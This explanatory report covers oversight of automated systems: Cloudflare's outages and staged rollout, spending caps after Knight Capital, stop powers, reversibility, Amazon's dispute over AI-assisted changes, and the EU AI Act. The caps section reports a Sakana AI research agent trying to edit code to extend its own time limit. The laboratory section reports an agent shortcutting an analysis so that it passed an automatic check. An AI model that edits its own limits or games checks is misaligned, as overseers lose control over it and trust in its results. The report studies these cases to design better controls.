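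One of Cloudflare's programs uses a machine learning model to score how likely each visit is to come from a bot. The program reads a list of features, the traits of a visit that the model looks at. Cloudflare makes a new list every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the list, and the list began to include many features twice. It normally had about 60 features, and the program had room for 200. When the list went over 200, the program crashed, and so did the software that routes visitors' traffic.

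A gradual change limits harm only if its effects also spread gradually. Engineers were changing the database in stages, but every five minutes a query ran on one part of it. If they had already changed that part, the query produced a bad list, which then went to every machine. With a tenth of the database changed, the whole network would fail about a tenth of the time. Because the network kept crashing and recovering, the team suspected an attack, which made the fault harder to find.

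An automated test detected the problem after three minutes. The team needed about two more hours to be confident that the list was the cause, and then 53 minutes to get a good list running everywhere.

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and could automatically reverse a bad release. But it didn't do this for changes to configuration, the settings and data files that control how the software behaves. Those changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published that December, said instant changes were often useful but "rarely necessary".

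By then Cloudflare had suffered a second outage. On 5 December, its engineers rushed out a change while protecting customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. They had good reason to hurry, since attackers wanted to exploit the weakness. For about 25 minutes, 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network stopped working.

Suppose Cloudflare had sent November's bad list to 1% of its machines and waited five minutes before sending it to the rest. If the automated test had still noticed the problem after three minutes, the fault would have caused about 6,000 times less downtime, measured in machine-minutes. The test might have been slower to notice failures on so few machines. If it had taken half an hour, a five-minute wait would have been too short, but a wait of at least half an hour would still have cut the downtime about 600-fold. Waiting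 also means that most machines receive each list later, which gives attackers longer to use a new method.

In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. It now releases most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if they cause trouble. A program that can't read a new list keeps using the old one. The company says November's fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but it is plausible because the fault caused obvious errors within minutes.

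Some of Cloudflare's systems release changes to customers on its free plan first, so these customers experience more of the faults. This is easier to defend when the customers pay nothing than it would be if a benefits agency tried new rules on its poorest claimants first.

### What the first group cannot reveal

For a fault that harms every machine it reaches, the expected share of machines harmed is

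f + (1 − f) × m

where f is the first group's share of all machines and m is the chance that the fault stays hidden during the wait. With a first group of 1% and a 10% chance of missing the fault, the expected share is 10.9%. Shrinking the first group to 0.1% only lowers this to 10.1%, but halving the chance of missing the fault lowers it to about 6%. Once the first group is small, an organisation gains more by watching it better or for longer than by shrinking it further.

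A company with a million machines sends a change to 10,000 of them, waits an hour, and then sends it to the rest if it sees no problem. The next table shows what that wait would reveal about different faults.

| Fault | Crashes during the wait | Machines harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes every machine at once | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes one machine in 1,000 at once | 10 | 10 if staff notice, 1,000 if they don't |
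| Crashes every machine on the first of next month | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Crashes only a model that the first group lacks | 0 | All machines of that model |
| Gives wrong answers without crashing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Ten extra crashes are easy to overlook if about ten machines crash in any ordinary hour. A program that counts crashes could probably tell 20 from 10, but not 11 from 10, and a fault affecting one machine in 10,000 would add only one crash. The fourth fault is a reason to choose the first group at random, because a company's own employees or free customers may not use the features that its largest customers depend on.

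Cloudflare's outage included a fault of the last kind. Its older routing software kept running when it received the bad list but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have blocked many real people. A release system that checked only for error messages would have missed this fault.

Wrong decisions about people also usually trigger no system error, and Robodebt's incorrect letters printed normally. A benefits agency could still use staged release if someone checked the first letters against payroll records before the rest went out. If 2% of letters are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong letter. If the checkers recognise only half of the wrong letters, they need a sample of 300 for the same chance of catching one.

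The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers usually see sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. Holding the whole batch until reviewers have checked the sample solves the problem of late review. It also helps people outside the sample if their decisions share a fault with the sampled ones, but not if a fault affects only a handful of them.

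### Caps

A cap makes software stop at a limit, as clerks do when they run out of hours. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires caps at most US stockbrokers that send orders directly to an exchange. Their controls must block any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. Each firm chooses its own limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

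Knight Capital's loss shows why the rule covers totals as well as single orders. The faulty program's average trade was worth only about $1,700, so a limit on order size would have let nearly all of its orders through. If software had enforced Knight's $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated, the firm would have lost about $140,000 instead of $460 million, assuming the same average loss per dollar traded. The rule was already in force that day, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under it.

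Knight's limit was useful because normal trading would rarely have reached it. Such a cap doesn't stop errors at normal volume, and Robodebt's managers had planned its huge volume. They would have needed a lower cap based on something else, such as how many people the agency could help when something went wrong. If one letter in five leads to a query and staff can answer 200 queries a day, the agency should send at most 1,000 letters a day. Clerks who both sent the letters and answered the phone imposed a similar limit without anyone planning it.

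A cap's safety also depends on what the system does when it reaches the cap. Cloudflare's program had a 200-feature cap to limit memory use, and it crashed on reaching it. Rejecting the new feature list and keeping the old one would have been much safer. People who see a cap coming may also rush to act first, as with trading halts.

An AI agent may also try to change its own limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of a research agent built by the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Developers therefore need to enforce any cap on actions in a system the agent can't edit. They also need to count actions across all copies of the agent, because ten copies with a cap of 100 each can take 1,000 actions.

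### Who may stop the system

A clerk who refuses to send a letter stops only that letter, so someone also needs the power to stop the whole run. EDPS lists several cases in which the people meant to provide a check lacked that power. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overruling because they feared scrutiny from above. In the UK in 2020, an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator had an outside advisory group, but it could not change how the regulator used the algorithm.

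The power to stop an automated system is safer with someone whose pay and targets don't depend on output. EDPS cites a European Commission study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests first.

One workable rule lets any person on duty halt the system but requires two people to restart it. The drawback is false alarms. If 50 people have this power and each halts the system by mistake once in 1,000 working days, it will stop needlessly about every 20 working days. That may be acceptable for debt letters, which can wait an hour, but not for a hospital's prescribing system. Software can also trigger some stops automatically, as Cloudflare's now does when errors rise after a release.

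Security controls can hinder people trying to stop a system. In both of Cloudflare's outages, access controls kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Some of those controls depended on the network that had failed. The company has since set up backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill in April 2026. Controls on starting an action can be slow, but emergency access must work quickly when other systems have failed.

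### Making actions reversible

Keeping a deleted file in a recycle bin for 30 days gives its owner some of the protection of a hold without making anyone wait for the deletion. An undo period also lets people reverse errors that appear only after an action takes effect, which a hold cannot do.

The hold model from earlier can be adapted for this. With an undo period of length W, the net value per action is

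V = p × (h − u) × (1 − e^(−λW)) − s × W

where u is the harm that remains after someone undoes the action, and s is the hourly cost of keeping the old version. The other terms have the same meaning as before. With the figures from the earlier example, the best possible hold was worth about $4.80 per action. If undoing a harmful action leaves $200 of harm and storage costs one cent an hour, a 24-hour undo period is worth about $7.80.

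The advantage disappears if u is close to h. No one can take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger, and the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank had withdrawn most of the money before anyone could recover it. An organisation still needs to hold or refuse such actions beforehand. Undoing a long run of actions can also be slow. At Amazon, some corrupted data took hours to repair, according to an internal document quoted in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*.

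### The dispute at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers could not check out or see prices, Fortune (2026) reported. Citing the *Financial Times*, Fortune added that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. The document was part of an argument about whether people should approve work done with AI.

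The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, also based on the *Financial Times*, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve changes made with AI. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

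The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the documents. A broader measure is less disputed. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, several outlets reported from internal documents that Amazon had introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 important systems. The reset was meant to add "controlled friction" to changes in these systems.

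Senior approval might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes, because a senior engineer would have caught the bad advice only if they knew the wiki page was out of date. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a wider impact than it should have. Staged release would have reduced that impact whether the advice came from an AI tool or a colleague. According to GeekWire, Amazon similarly blames the earlier outage involving its coding agent Kiro on misconfigured access rights.

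### The case against routine approvals

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against routine approvals in The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (June 2026). He said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared this to the "normalization of deviance", in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal.

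Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* describes his alternative, which is to decide more in advance. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a log shows who it was working for. An agent that helps update a database may propose changes but not delete it. People approve actions only where their judgement is needed.

Amazon sells AI agents, which attract more customers if they interrupt less. Still, the evidence on reviewers mostly supports Brandwine. He may even overrate them, since Anthropic's testers did a poor job from the start. His alternative also has a weakness, because people in Yan's experiment seldom forbade risky actions in advance when they could. An organisation that wants narrow permissions probably has to set them itself rather than leave them to each user.

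Brandwine doesn't want to abolish approvals. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still explains to customers how to add them to agents, including approvals by a separate reviewer.

### Overseeing agents in a laboratory

Passi and Singh studied a group of biologists and computer scientists testing AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In their report for the research institute Data & Society, they argue that a person can intervene usefully only if that person knows what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it. They think developers provide too many pause buttons and approval requests and too little help in understanding what an agent has done.

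In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists noticed the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps.

If three flies moved at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, an agent that measured only the second fly would report the correct average of 10. If it picked either of the others next time, it would be off by 6. Someone who checked only the final number would have no reason to reject the correct result, even though the method was unreliable.

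Checking every step takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour at a normal pace. For another task, a researcher in the laboratory used a quicker check. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If they didn't, there was an error earlier in the analysis. But the plot could still look right if every label was off by one video frame.

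People can also guide an agent before it starts. This fits the finding that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests. But someone who spells out every step may have already done most of the work. The study describes how scientists work and doesn't measure how many more errors they would catch with better tools.

### Making reviewers think

Some proposals aim to make reviewers reason before they answer. EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's, when there is time, and says they may need to explain why they reject its output. But if reviewers must explain only rejections, approval becomes the easier choice. It would be better to ask for a reason when someone approves a risky action, such as a sentence on what the action will change and why that is safe.

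None of the experiments described in this report tested a requirement for written reasons on people who approve an agent's actions. Reviewers might soon paste in the same sentence each time, much as Bainbridge's plant operators could write down readings without noticing them. The extra time also limits how often an employer can ask for reasons. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 200 requests a day would take an hour and 40 minutes, but reasons for the five riskiest would take under three minutes.

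Planted tests are another option. Airport X-ray scanners can show screeners fake images of weapons at unpredictable moments and immediately tell them whether they spotted each one. This gives the employer a measured catch rate, which few organisations have for people who approve automated decisions.

Planting fake harmful requests may also make reviewers stricter. In the signal detection model described earlier, a reviewer blocked 44% of harmful requests when one request in 1,000 was harmful, and 84% when it was one in 100. Planting enough fakes to raise the apparent share to one in 100 could therefore nearly double the catch rate, but the reviewer would also block 16% of harmless requests instead of 1.6%. The benefit depends on the fakes looking like real harmful requests and on people responding to how common harmful requests seem. Yan's results give some reason to doubt the second condition.

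### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

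A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it. If lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm. The rule doesn't require the two people to have different information. If both only compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match, they may easily make the same mistake.

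An amending law has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote identification and decisions about welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

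The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt even if it had applied in Australia, because it excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Its high-risk list also leaves out most coding agents. EU data protection law covers some of what the Act omits, since it restricts important decisions about people based solely on automated processing, whether or not the software counts as AI.

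EDPS criticises several assumptions that would make such laws ineffective. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, although it may not recognise them as unusual. Another is that a decision is no longer automated once a person approves it. An audit of Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time. This could mean that the system was usually right or that officers rarely questioned it. EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions.

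It also rejects human oversight as an excuse for using a poor system. A regulator can check a broker's cap by sending a test order that exceeds it. Checking whether a welfare officer can effectively oversee software is much harder, and planted errors may be the best way to do it.

### Controls that people switch off

A control that slows work down gives people a reason to get round it. According to the document quoted by Briefly, some of Amazon's failures happened where a rule requiring two people to authorise code changes was missing or had been bypassed. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off. The Polish managers removed a control without changing the software when they banned advisers from overruling it.

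Organisations can make controls harder to skip. Cloudflare made staged release the default for configuration changes, so teams no longer have to build it themselves. An AI reviewer compares new code with the company's engineering rules, and code that seems to break them needs an extra human review. An organisation can allow emergency exceptions as long as each one expires, is recorded and is reported to someone outside the team. If staff use the exception for a third of all changes, either the control is too slow or managers are ignoring it.

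If senior managers want a control gone, only someone they can't overrule, such as a regulator or a court, can keep it in place. The market access rule did not prevent Knight's losses, but it let the SEC penalise the firm for failing to enforce its own limit, which gave other brokers a reason to check theirs.

Human review also takes a lot of staff time. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, points out that peer review needs the kind of experienced engineers Amazon has been laying off. In the benefits office, reading all 10,000 letters a day for five minutes each would take 833 hours, a full day's work for about 104 people. Checking a sample of 150 before the rest go out would take two people.

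The sample would not protect a claimant whose letter has a rare error. To protect her, the office would need a phone number that someone answers and a rule that it takes no money from her until it has replied.
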